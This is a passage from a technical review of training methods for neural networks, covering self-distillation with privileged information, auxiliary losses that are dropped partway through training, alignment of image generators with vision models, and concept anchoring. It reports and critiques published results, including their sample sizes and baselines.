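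Each condition is a single training run tested on 30 problems, so the ranking of the successful contexts is uncertain. The "Nothing" row is also a poor baseline. If the teacher had the same weights and exactly the same input as the student, the two would make identical predictions, the loss would be zero, and training would not change the model. The fall to 1 per cent suggests that something else differed, perhaps the wording of the prompt.

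### Thinking mode as a hidden advantage

The teacher often has another advantage besides access to the solution. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, which researchers can switch on or off, in which they reason at length before answering. In the original recipe, a teacher with thinking mode on scores the responses of a student with it off, so the teacher has something to pass on even without a solution.

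Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, measured how much of the gain from self-distillation comes from showing the teacher a reference solution. They wrote the reference for each of 5,319 problems in six ways, from the bare answer to a complete reasoning trace, and compared each version with a teacher that saw only the problem. With Qwen3-1.7B, training without any reference raised accuracy by 1.80 points, and training with the answer to a different problem raised it by 1.67. A polished solution raised it by 3.10 points, but the 1.30-point advantage over no reference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With SmolLM3-3B, a full trace added 2 points halfway through training, but by the end all the students had fallen below the base model.

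Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, traced the information from teacher to student to find where it gets lost. They began with problems that the model had failed to solve in twelve attempts. With the solution in its context, the teacher solved between 41 and 64 per cent of these, depending on model size, compared with at most 3 per cent without it. The teacher can therefore use z, but it is poor at judging the student's responses. It flagged only 13 to 26 per cent of those that contained a verified mistake, and its token probabilities didn't consistently separate correct responses from incorrect ones.

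At the end of training, students whose teacher used thinking mode and was given only the problem outscored those whose teacher was also given the solution. The gaps were 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points at the three model sizes, though the smallest is within the margin of error. Qiu and Agarwal call this pattern "reasoning arbitrage" because it moves ability from one mode of a model to another. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) similarly describes privileged teachers as "thinking switches".

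The same audit provides the best evidence that solutions do contribute. When teacher and student both have thinking mode on, a teacher that sees only the problem can't improve the student, so any gain must come from the solution. In this setting, standard self-distillation ended 1.9 to 3.6 points below the base model. Purified OPSD, a variant that discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone, ended 0.7 to 1.9 points above it.

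More detail in z doesn't reliably help. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced full solutions with short hints, such as the name of a method or the category of the problem. At 8 billion parameters, the best hint brought the average score to 68.2 per cent, compared with 66.7 for full solutions and 66.8 for bare answers. The smallest model did best with full solutions. Bare answers failed in Ichihara and colleagues' test with 4 billion parameters but did about as well as full solutions here. Tian and colleagues' teacher had thinking mode on, which probably explains the difference.

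All four groups measured scores or token probabilities. None of these results shows whether the solution changed what a student's activations encode.

### Students that learn unearned confidence

A teacher model that is given the solution can reason without expressing doubt. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solve 100 problems with different amounts of help. They counted how often it used ten words that signal doubt, including "wait", "perhaps" and "check".

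| Help in the prompt | Share solved | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written earlier with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses. Its score on AIME 2024 fell slightly, from 54.8 to 51.0 per cent, when it had written the responses unaided, but fell to 20.2 per cent when it had written them with access to the solution. In on-policy self-distillation with full solutions, the model lost about 40 per cent of its AIME 2024 score. The drop was smaller when the solutions left out the reasoning.

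One explanation is the averaging argument, which says that a student that cannot see z can only learn the teacher's average behavior across values of z. The teacher's next mathematical step varies with the solution it is given, but it skips the "wait" whichever solution it has. The student therefore learns the confident style without the knowledge that justified it.

Kim and colleagues' two sets of responses differed greatly in length as well as in how much doubt they expressed. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a cleaner test, in which models were trained on 800 of their own reasoning traces, generated with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. All four models got worse on AIME 2024. One fell from 50 to 30 per cent, a drop of six problems out of 30. But suppressed doubt can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and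 colleagues found that privileged teachers discourage expressions of uncertainty both in runs that improve the student and in runs that harm it. Weakening the loss on those words hardly changed how often the student used them.

The problem arises because the student has to match predictions that depend on z, so some methods keep z out of the target. In *Le Critique* (2026), only a value model receives the privileged information. It estimates how well a response is going, which reduces the noise in reinforcement learning, and under stated conditions it leaves the best possible policy unchanged. *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses z to decide how hard to train on each step of a demonstration. A frozen model scores the step with and without a hint about the action that follows, and steps that the hint makes more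 predictable get more weight. One model trained this way solved 59 of 89 programming tasks, the same number as with ordinary fine-tuning, and kept more of its other abilities.

### Agents that cannot succeed without help

The strongest positive result for language models comes from tasks that a model rarely completes unaided. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained small models to plan trips and handle customer-service requests by calling software tools. Companies that sell access to leading models usually hide the models' reasoning, so a developer can record a strong agent's actions but not the reasoning behind them. Penaloza and colleagues used these records as z, in the form of full tool calls, only the tools' names, or hints that the small model wrote for itself from a successful record.

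Their main method, π-Distill, uses one set of weights as both teacher and student and maximises

$$J=\alpha J_{\text{teacher}}+(1-\alpha)J_{\text{student}}$$

The teacher term rewards the model for completing tasks with z in its prompt and penalises it for departing from what it would do without z. The student term trains the model, without z, to reproduce the teacher's successful attempts. Qwen3-8B did better with this training than with the standard recipe of fine-tuning on a strong model's behaviour followed by reinforcement learning, even when the strong model's reasoning was available for fine-tuning. The improvement extended to airline bookings and seven search tasks that were not in the training data.

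Reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce until a model succeeds at least occasionally. Here z produces the first successes, whereas Qiu and Agarwal's students mostly became more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. That would explain why privileged information helps agents but adds so little in competition mathematics. The main comparison is with other training methods, so it can't show how much of the gain depends on z matching the task. Penaloza and colleagues attribute the transfer to representations that teacher and student share because they have the same weights. This is a reasonable guess, but their evidence consists of task scores, which don't measure representations directly.

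### Instructions and traits the student never sees

In context distillation, which Snell and colleagues proposed in 2022, z is an instruction or a set of examples in the teacher's prompt. The student learns to behave as if z were in its own prompt. When the instruction is the same for every input, z has a single value, so averaging over it loses nothing and a flexible enough student can match the teacher exactly. A developer could use this to move a rule of conduct from the prompt, where a user might override it, into the weights.

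The kind of context affects the direction in which those weights change. In *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Davion and Rui (2026) trained 27 versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on three datasets. The teacher saw a worked solution, feedback on an earlier attempt, or a rephrased question, each from one of three sources. They compared the directions of the weight changes by their cosine. Versions that shared the kind of context but not its source had an average cosine of 0.57, compared with 0.26 for versions that shared the source but not the kind, and 0.03 for versions trained on different datasets. Each version was trained only once, and the researchers did not examine activations. The results are still evidence that the content of z affects the model's internals, sometimes with little change in scores. On the mathematics dataset, eight of the nine changes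 in accuracy were within the margin of error.

*Behavioral Traits as Privileged Supervision for Self-Distilled Reasoning* (2026) applies the method to honesty. The teacher's prompt contains an instruction instead of a solution. The instruction begins "Please answer the problem honestly and do not cheat" and asks for careful checks and no unsupported conclusions. For each response, the researchers compute how much the instruction raises or lowers the average log-probability that the teacher assigns to the student's tokens. If the instruction raises this average for a correct response or lowers it for a wrong one, training moves the student towards the teacher. In the opposite cases, training pushes the student slightly away from the teacher, or skips the response if it hit the length limit.

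The researchers tested whether the student models decline to answer questions that lack necessary information. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the proportion of these questions that a model declines to answer with the proportion of its abstentions that are correct.

| Model | Base | Teacher with solution | Teacher with honesty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.2 | 49.7 | 54.9 |
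| Qwen3-4B | 44.7 | 51.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.0 | 59.9 | 63.0 |

Average accuracy on mathematics also rose by 3 to 5 points. Most of the improvement in abstention comes from one of three question sets. That set must be small, because a single answerable question is worth 2.5 points of accuracy. The researchers chose which checkpoint to report by its score on the same mathematics tests, which inflates those results. The training also uses the correctness of every response, so the instruction isn't the only source of information. Instructions to plan ahead or explore alternatives also improved results, which suggests that part of the benefit has little to do with honesty.

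Distillation can also pass on unintended traits. Cloud and colleagues (2026) showed that a student may acquire a teacher's dispositions from training text that shows no visible sign of them. A developer who distils an honesty prompt would therefore want to know what else the student acquired. Abstention scores don't measure this, so the developer would need to use probes and erasure tests to compare students trained with the honesty instruction to students trained with an irrelevant one.

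## Experiments that switch the objective off partway through training

In most of the experiments so far, the extra objective stayed on until training ended, so the main loss never had time to undo its effect. A stricter design switches the objective off partway and continues with the main loss alone. If the main loss works against a feature or doesn't maintain it, the feature then has thousands of steps to fade.

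To measure the lasting effect of an objective that was switched off partway through training, researchers have to compare the model with one that never had the objective. Many papers instead emphasise the comparison with a model that kept the objective to the end, which shows only whether keeping it on for the rest of training helped or hurt.

The learning rate matters too. In the one-weight example, the time available for decay is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Many training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, so even a long final phase may undo little of the objective's effect.

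### Critical learning periods

The idea that early training can have permanent effects came from research on animal vision. Kittens that grow up with one eye covered during a sensitive period early in life can permanently lose sharp vision in that eye. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same pattern in image classifiers. They blurred the training photographs for the first part of training, then trained the network on sharp ones for 160 more epochs (passes through the data). If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher, up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images. A 40-epoch blur raised the error most around epoch 30 and had almost no effect later in training.

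Turning the photographs upside down or shuffling the labels did no lasting harm. Achille and colleagues concluded that the early epochs determine the low-level features, such as fine detail, and that a network can't easily reorganise them afterwards. The effect also appeared with a constant learning rate, so a falling learning rate can't be the whole explanation.

Blurring changes the data rather than the loss. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) came closer to testing a training-only objective by switching weight decay on and off during training. Weight decay penalises large weights and leaves no component in the finished model. Networks that had it for only the first 100 of 200 epochs ended with about 5 per cent error, the same as networks that kept it throughout. Networks that had it only from epoch 50 to the end finished with about 7 per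 cent error.

A loss with a single minimum can't produce this result, because gradient descent would reach that minimum once the penalty was gone. A deep network has many solutions that fit its training data perfectly, and the early penalty seems to influence which group of them it reaches. The weights kept moving after the penalty ended, so the network wasn't stuck.

In the experiments by Golatkar and colleagues, the learning rate fell by 3 per cent per epoch, to about 5 per cent of its initial value by epoch 100. A schedule that lowered the rate in a few large drops gave similar results, but a test with a constant rate was inconclusive because the network did not converge. They measured accuracy and the size of the weights, but not which features the networks had learned.

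### Dropping prediction heads in stages

*Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models* (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2025) applied this design to multi-token prediction, whose extra heads tend to make small language models worse. In the paper's "reverse curriculum", a model starts with several heads and loses them one at a time at equal intervals. A model with four heads loses one after each of the first three quarters of training and spends the last quarter on next-token prediction alone.

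They trained models with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters in two versions, one that read ordinary subword tokens and one that read single bytes, which in English text are mostly single characters. The table shows results for four heads, each a single linear layer. The first two measures show how well the model predicts text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. LAMBADA tests whether the model can predict the last word of a passage. BLiMP gives the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model prefers the grammatical sentence.

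| Model | Training | Held-out text | LAMBADA | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subword, 1.3B | Next-token | 1.08 | 1.34 | 71.80 |
| | Four heads throughout | 1.19 | 1.61 | 67.48 |
| | Heads dropped in stages | 1.12 | 1.43 | 69.74 |
| Subword, 3B | Next-token | 1.03 | 1.17 | 74.93 |
| | Four heads throughout | 1.12 | 1.44 | 72.20 |
| | Heads dropped in stages | 1.06 | 1.26 | 73.70 |
| Byte, 1.3B | Next-token | 1.14 | 1.06 | 66.97 |
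| | Four heads throughout | 1.16 | 1.09 | 69.13 |
| | Heads dropped in stages | 1.12 | 1.05 | 70.36 |
| Byte, 3B | Next-token | 1.07 | 1.00 | 71.20 |
| | Four heads throughout | 1.08 | 1.00 | 71.42 |
| | Heads dropped in stages | 1.06 | 0.96 | 72.47 |

In every row of the table, dropping the heads in stages beat keeping them. This is unsurprising because the trunk no longer had to support competing predictions at the end of training, and it shows little about whether the heads' effect on the trunk lasts after they are removed.

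The subword models remained worse on all three measures than models trained only on next-token prediction. The extra heads may have done lasting harm, or the models may just have had less training devoted to the next token. The byte models ended slightly better than their next-token counterparts, so the benefit of the extra heads persisted after the objective was switched off. With eight heads, the byte models still did better on BLiMP but not consistently on text prediction. Two multiple-choice tests of general knowledge produced no clear ranking, and most scores were not far above chance.

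Aynetdinov and Akbik suggest that small models can predict several bytes ahead more easily than several subwords, because a byte carries less information. The training text has about 3.5 bytes per subword token, so four byte-level heads predict only about as far ahead as a subword model's ordinary head. The byte-level and subword models therefore had very different tasks, and the byte-level result doesn't show that predicting several words ahead has a lasting benefit.

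The test of durability was also mild, because the learning rate had already fallen to about 25 per cent of its peak when the last quarter of training began. The last quarter accounts for only about 7 per cent of the sum of all step sizes. Each result appears to come from a single run.

A larger test, with a 1.3-billion-parameter subword model and 10 billion tokens, gave similar results. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 47 for next-token training, 57 with four heads throughout and 50 with the staged schedule. The comparison slightly favours next-token training because each head was a transformer layer taken from the trunk, so the models trained with multiple heads used fewer layers when tested.

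The paper's results section says that the staged models did not generate better text than next-token models, while its conclusion says that they did. A language model acting as judge rated the staged byte models higher than their next-token counterparts, but most staged models scored lower than next-token models on closeness in meaning to the original text. The two exceptions, the 3-billion-parameter byte model with four heads and the subword model trained on 10 billion tokens, were ahead by less than half a point on a scale where scores ranged from about 40 to 53.

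### Why a failing head doesn't prove that the trunk forgot

The staged schedule largely removed the speed-up that extra heads can provide by drafting tokens. Byte models kept a modest speed-up, while subword models were about as slow as next-token models. In the 3-billion-parameter subword models with four heads, almost none of the tokens drafted by the extra heads passed verification.

A head can fail even though the trunk still encodes future tokens, because later training can change how the trunk encodes them. Suppose a head reads a feature from the first of two activations, and later training moves that feature to the second. The head now reads the wrong activation, although the feature is as decodable as before. More generally, if a linear head W reads the activations h, and later training turns them into Rh for some invertible matrix R, the old head computes WRh, which may be meaningless.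 A new head with weights WR⁻¹ would recover the original output exactly.

To distinguish forgetting from relocation, researchers have to freeze the trunk and train a fresh probe. Aynetdinov and Akbik did not do this.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, ran both tests on speech-recognition models, but they switched the language of the training data rather than an auxiliary loss. In one experiment, a model learned German for 8,400 updates and then only French. To track what remained of the German, they connected the model's changing encoder, the part that processes sound, to a decoder from a German model. After 4,000 updates, this decoder predicted 25.9 per cent of the next tokens correctly, compared with 25.4 per cent when it received shuffled inputs instead of the real sound, so it was getting almost nothing useful from the encoder.

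Newly trained linear probes on the early layers of the German-first model, however, identified German speech sounds more accurately than probes on a model that had learned only French. The German-first model also relearned German in 14 per cent fewer steps than the French-only model needed to learn it, and in 13 per cent fewer than a model that had started with English. Swapping the earliest layers between the German-first and French-only models reduced this advantage more than swapping later layers. The team had deliberately left out the usual late reduction in the learning rate, so the traces of German did not survive merely because the updates became tiny.

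These traces were small and mostly limited to the first four of twelve layers. The later layers, where one would expect features for whole words, kept almost none. An old head can therefore fail even when forgetting is only partial, and only newly trained probes at each layer can show how much has been lost.

No comparable test exists for language models. *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (2026) trained two-layer models on English and then on German or Finnish, with one run per condition and 2,490 sentences per language. It did not vary when the second language began, so it can't show whether a critical period exists.

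### Training on bags of tokens

Language models can also start with a different objective and switch completely to next-token prediction. Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle (2026), in *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition*, describe such a method, developed at the AI company Nous Research. In the first phase, the model reads and predicts small groups of tokens, which they call bags. With bags of two, "The capital of France is Paris" becomes three bags: "The capital", "of France" and "is Paris". The model receives the average of the two token codes in each bag. After the second bag, it has to predict that "is" and "Paris" come next, in either order. For a bag of s tokens, the loss is

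$$L_{\text{bag}} = -\frac{1}{s}\sum_{y\,\in\,\text{next bag}} \log p(y)$$

where p is the probability that the model's single head assigns to each token. The model can't write usable text at this stage. In the second phase, training returns to ordinary tokens and next-token prediction. Strictly speaking, the bag loss replaces the main objective for a while instead of being added to it.

At the switch, the loss jumps by 1 to 2 nats (units of log-probability) and recovers within a few thousand steps. Peng and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models with bags of six for the first 6,000 steps:

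| Training | Steps | Tokens read | GPU hours | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 20,000 | 42 billion | 247 | 2.808 |
| Bags, then next-token | 20,000 | 105 billion | 247 | 2.676 |
| Next-token | 50,000 | 105 billion | 622 | 2.640 |

With the same amount of computation, the model that began by predicting bags did clearly better than the next-token model. Its gain lasted through 14,000 steps of next-token training, most of them at the full learning rate, which makes this a harder test than the staged removal of heads. But it was also trained on two and a half times as much text, and a next-token model trained on that same amount did even better, so much of the gain may come from the extra text rather than from predicting bags.

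In another experiment, Peng and colleagues had the model read ordinary tokens but predict the next four as an unordered bag for the first half of training. The final loss was lower than with next-token training throughout, even though the model saw no extra text. This is the best evidence here that a temporary prediction target can leave a lasting benefit in a subword language model, although they did not repeat the run. Aynetdinov and Akbik's subword models, by contrast, fell behind. Peng and colleagues used one head and ignored word order, which may have made the target easier for the trunk to combine with next-token prediction.

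In a third test, the researchers kept the trunk at the switch but replaced the input codes and the output head with random ones. The final loss rose to 2.938, worse than that of a model never trained on bags. They take this to support the idea that the method works because the trunk's inputs and outputs stay compatible across the two phases. The trunk may still have learned useful features, because the new layers had to be trained from scratch in the remaining steps, and their large early errors could have damaged those features. The researchers don't report the same replacement on a next-token model, which would have provided a baseline.

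The largest run used a model with 10 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for any token. It reached a slightly lower loss than next-token training (2.236 against 2.252) in 39 per cent of the GPU hours, and scored higher on the four benchmarks reported. It had again processed about twice as much text.

Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* proposes that some attention circuits learned from bags should still work after the switch. The company has not tested this. It did find that switching halfway through training or later left too few steps to repair the output head and raised the final loss.

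### Aligning an image generator with a vision model

Image generators offer the clearest case of an auxiliary loss that helps for a while and then seems to get in the way. A diffusion model learns to generate pictures by removing noise from noisy ones. To do this well, it needs features for objects and their layout, which it learns slowly from the denoising loss alone. Representation alignment, or REPA, speeds this up by pulling the generator's activations towards those of a vision model that already has such features, usually DINOv2. A small extra network g translates the activations h from one middle layer of the generator into DINOv2's format, and the loss is

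$$L_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos\big(y_n,\;g(h_n)\big)$$

Here N is the number of patches in the image, and y_n is DINOv2's representation of patch n. DINOv2 receives the clean image while the generator receives only a noisy version, so the clean image is privileged information. Engineers discard g and DINOv2 after training.

In *REPA Works Until It Doesn't*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that alignment with DINOv2 should end partway through training. DINOv2 was built to recognise what is in an image, so its activations omit much of the fine texture that a generator eventually has to produce. In one test, the generator's early progress was almost the same when they removed fine detail from the images given to DINOv2, so alignment seems to transmit mainly coarse structure.

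They also measured the cosine between the gradients of the alignment and denoising losses at one layer, using 960 images. The table shows the results for two low noise levels, where the generator produces fine detail.

| Training steps | Lowest noise level (t = 0.02) | Slightly more noise (t = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 200,000 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 300,000 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 400,000 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
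| 500,000 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| 600,000 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| 4,000,000 | −0.21 | −0.49 |

Wang and colleagues describe a progression from agreement to independence to conflict. The figures support this only loosely. The early agreement is tiny, the sign keeps changing between 300,000 and 600,000 steps, and strong conflict appears only at 4 million.

The generator minimises the denoising loss plus the alignment loss until step τ, and only the denoising loss after that. Step τ can be fixed or set to the point where the cosine becomes low. The main experiments fixed τ at 100,000 steps for the smallest model and 250,000 for the others. They also used a stronger form of alignment that makes the generator copy DINOv2's attention patterns. For this combined loss, the cosine at low noise was slightly negative at 250,000 steps, but at 270,000 it was positive at every measured noise level, so the cosine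 is a poor guide to exactly when to stop.

The next table gives FID, a standard score for how far generated images differ statistically from real ones. Lower is better.

| Model size | Steps | No alignment | Alignment kept on | Alignment stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 400,000 | 33.0 | 21.3 | 19.6 |
| 458 million | 400,000 | 18.8 | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| 675 million | 400,000 | not reported | 5.5 | 7.3 |
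| 675 million | 500,000 | 14.8 | 8.1 | 5.3 |

Stopping alignment helped both smaller models. In the largest, continued alignment was ahead at 400,000 steps but well behind at 500,000. This reversal is suspicious because the model also got worse when Wang and colleagues stopped alignment at 400,000 steps, with its FID rising from 5.5 to 7.4 over the next 100,000. The decline was smaller than with continued alignment, but the 5.5 may still be an unusually good checkpoint or an error. Stopping at 100,000 steps was too early for this model and produced worse final images than continued alignment.

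The comparison with models that never had alignment is more informative about whether its benefit lasts. The smallest model spent three quarters of its training on the denoising loss alone and still finished far ahead of a model trained without alignment. The largest unaligned model still had an FID of 8.6 after 7 million steps, compared with 5.3 for the stopped model after 500,000, which is evidence against the benefit being only a head start that the unaligned model would eventually make up. It is unknown whether the stopped model's features still resembled DINOv2's, because the researchers report no measurements of them after alignment stopped.

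Developers have already adopted this practice. Motif Technologies' *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) describes a text-to-video generator trained in ten stages. Stage 1 uses still images and aligns the generator with DINOv2. Stages 2 and 3 add low-resolution video and align the generator with V-JEPA, a vision model trained on video. Motif Technologies turns alignment off permanently at stage 4, when the resolution rises from 144 to 360 lines. It cites the finding that alignment becomes counterproductive, and adds that V-JEPA's features capture overall motion but are patchy across the image, which makes them a poor guide to fine detail.

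The finished system scored 83.76 per cent on VBench, a test of video quality, ahead of a rival with seven times as many parameters. This result cannot be credited to the early stop, because Stage 4 also brought in a new text encoder and the company did not train a version without alignment or one that kept alignment on throughout.

### What researchers measured after the switch

| What was switched off | Measured afterwards | Compared with never using it? | Features probed afterwards? |
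|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Accuracy, size of weights | Yes | No |
| Extra prediction heads | Loss, benchmarks, text quality, drafting speed | Yes | No |
| Bags of tokens | Loss, benchmarks | Yes | No |
| Alignment in image generators | Image quality | Yes | No |
| Alignment in Motif-Video 2B | Video quality of the whole system | No | No |

There is therefore fairly good evidence that performance gains last for weight decay and image alignment, and more tentative evidence for language models. No study in the table tested whether the features the objective produced were still decodable, or whether the model still used them. The only new probes were on Plantinga and colleagues' speech models, where the language changed but the objective stayed the same.

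The missing experiment would take little compute for the staged schedule. Researchers could save the trunk each time a head is dropped, save a next-token model's trunk at the same steps, and train a new linear head on each saved copy to predict distant tokens. If the new heads performed better on the staged model through the end of training, its trunk would have kept information that its old heads could no longer decode.

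## Experiments that aim for representations people can read

Most of the objectives described so far exist to improve a network's performance. Some researchers instead add losses or constraints that should make its internals easier for people to understand. They use "interpretable" in at least four senses, each with its own measure:

| What "interpretable" means | A typical measure |
|---|---|
| A concept lies in a known place | The angle between the concept's activations and a direction chosen in advance |
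| Features are separate | The damage to other concepts when one is deleted |
| Circuits are small | The number of connections a network needs for one task |
| Edits have the expected effect | The change in the output when someone alters a concept |

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. One example is the reverse-reasoning circuit in Huang and colleagues' simplified transformer. A network can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so calling it "more interpretable" means little without specifying the measure.

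### Anchoring a single colour

In concept anchoring, researchers choose a direction for a concept before training and add a loss that pulls the concept towards it. Usually, they search for the direction after training, with a probe. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* describes an early test of anchoring on an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. The input was a colour, given as three numbers for red, green and blue. It passed through 16 hidden units to a bottleneck of four activations, then through another 16 units back to three numbers.

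Four penalties acted on the bottleneck activations z:

- Planarity pulled vivid colours towards the plane of the first two activations by penalising the other two.
- Unitarity pushed z towards length 1, which places it on the surface of a sphere.
- Repulsion pushed different colours apart in angle.
- Anchoring pulled colours with the label "red" towards a fixed point.

The bottleneck has four activations rather than three because a point on the surface of a sphere in four dimensions can vary in three ways, as a colour can.

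The labels were deliberately unreliable. Pure red received its label only about half the time, and similar colours sometimes received it too. A developer who labelled web text automatically would face the same kind of noise. Red still went where the researchers wanted it, and the vivid hues ended up evenly spaced around a circle in the order of a colour wheel, although no label specified that order.

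The wheel is partly expected, because two of the penalties push points to lie in a plane and have length 1, which puts them on a circle. Vivid hues also form a closed loop in the input, and the decoder has to tell them apart, so a smooth encoder will tend to keep them in order. The anchor then only has to rotate the circle until red is in the right place. The experiment is better evidence for the narrower claim that a weak, noisy pull on one concept can fix its location.

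### Suppressing and deleting red

A known location is useful if edits there do what people expect. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested this on a revised autoencoder. The network now rescales z to length 1 exactly, a step that remains after training. Apart from the planarity term, the loss is

$$L = \|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda_{\text{sep}}\,\underset{i\neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(z_i\cdot z_j)^{100} + \lambda_{\text{red}}\sum_{\text{red}}(1 - z\cdot v)$$

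Here x is the colour, x̂ is its reconstruction, and v is the direction chosen for red, (1, 0, 0, 0). The exponent of 100 restricts repulsion almost entirely to colours with nearly parallel activations. A cosine of 0.99 gives a penalty of 0.37, while 0.9 gives 0.00003.

Only about 83 of 96,064 training samples, or 0.09 per cent, carried the label "red". The method may need more labels than this figure suggests, because the samples came from a grid of just 512 colours. Each colour appeared about 188 times, whereas text rarely repeats this much. Pure red would therefore have received around 15 labels even at the low labelling rate of 8 per cent.

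Fraser and Wielopolski made two kinds of edit. Suppression leaves the weights alone and subtracts red's direction from the activations while the network runs:

$$z' = z - \alpha\,(z\cdot v)\,v, \qquad \alpha = \max(0,\; z\cdot v)$$

Deletion permanently zeroes every weight into and out of the first activation. The next table shows how much each edit raised the reconstruction error, which was 0.00 before the edits. For comparison, replacing pure red with medium grey gives an error of 0.25.

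| Colour | Red anchored: suppression | Red anchored: deletion | Red isolated: suppression | Red isolated: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the anchored network, deleting red also destroyed cyan. Cyan lies opposite red on the colour wheel, so the network encoded it with negative values of the activation that encoded red. Suppression spared cyan only because its formula ignores negative values. To isolate red, the researchers added a fifth activation and two further losses that pushed all colours away from red's activation and from the direction opposite red. Deletion then removed red and left the other colours intact.

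These figures come from one network per experiment, chosen from 60 runs partly for how selective its edit was. Across all the runs, similarity to red predicted the damage from suppression with an average R² of 0.95 (standard deviation 0.02). It predicted the damage from deletion less consistently, with an average R² of 0.86 (standard deviation 0.15).

Fraser and Wielopolski also had to change the weights of the losses by hand during training, since no fixed setting worked well. One of these schedules provides a small test of whether a loss's effect lasts. The weight of the loss that kept other colours out of red's activation fell to nearly zero halfway through training, while the learning rate stayed high. At the end, the activation was still clear enough for a clean deletion. The test is only partial, because the anchor loss remained active.

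The edits confirm that the decoder uses the anchored direction, which is almost unavoidable in this network because z is the decoder's only input. In a transformer, information can travel along many routes and may bypass an anchored layer. The project has since anchored red in a transformer. Red was represented in the intended place and accuracy on the task did not fall, but the project left steering for a later experiment.

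It is also unclear how much anchoring improves on the usual method, because the researchers did not make the same edits in an autoencoder trained without the anchor. A probe might have found an equally good direction for red there. Colour is an unusually easy case because it has three dimensions, exact labels and an obvious measure of similarity, while a concept such as deception has none of these. The autoencoder is also small, with only a few hundred weights.

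### Concept layers that stay in the model

Concept bottleneck models make named concepts part of the architecture. These image classifiers predict concepts, such as a black wing, and then classify the image using only those predictions.

Concept bottleneck models are a boundary case for training-only objectives. The loss that trains the concept predictions is used only during training, but the concept layer stays in the deployed model and every answer passes through it. When a prediction head is discarded after training, nothing comparable forces the model to use the feature that the head predicted, so success with concept bottlenecks is weak evidence about discarded heads.

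The auxiliary loss in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* is even further from the standard case. The full training loss is

$$L = -\log p(y\mid x) - \lambda\log p(c\mid x) - \alpha\log p(y\mid c)$$

where x is the image, c its true concepts and y the correct answer. The last term is the auxiliary head loss. It trains the final layer, which turns concepts into an answer, on true concepts instead of predicted ones. Neither c nor y depends on the trunk's weights, so this term sends no gradient to the trunk. It can affect the trunk only indirectly, because the main loss reaches the trunk through the final layer.

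The extra loss raised the correction score (the average accuracy while a user fixes the concepts) by one to two points and changed little else. The score rose because the loss trained the final layer on the same kind of input it receives once every concept is right. The three models tested were a standard bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts, a stochastic version, and the new latent-class model, which also updates related concepts after each correction. Concept accuracy stayed the same in all three, so there is no sign that the representation changed.

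In the main comparison, the latent-class model's correction score on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was 1.5 points higher than the stochastic model's, but only the latent-class model used the auxiliary loss. The test also showed that the lead was 0.5 points when both models used the loss.

The concept loss, weighted by λ, does reach the trunk, and giving it more weight had a cost. These are percentages for the latent-class model on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs:

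| Weight λ | Concepts correct | Answers correct | Correction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.11 | 74.97 | 85.13 |
| 0.3 | 86.45 | 74.19 | 84.87 |
| 1 | 86.48 | 71.24 | 84.48 |
| 3 | 86.40 | 69.26 | 84.16 |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 3 lowered answer accuracy by almost six points and improved the concept predictions by 0.3. The correction score also fell, so extra pressure on the concepts did not make the model easier to correct.

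Much larger models now use concept layers. Guide Labs' *scaling inherently interpretable language models* describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that attributes its output to human-understandable concepts and lets a user steer them without retraining. Here too, the concepts are part of the deployed model. Steerling-8B is competitive with open models that took 2 to 16 times as much compute to train, so the performance penalty at this scale may be modest.

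### A readable concept that the model uses for something else

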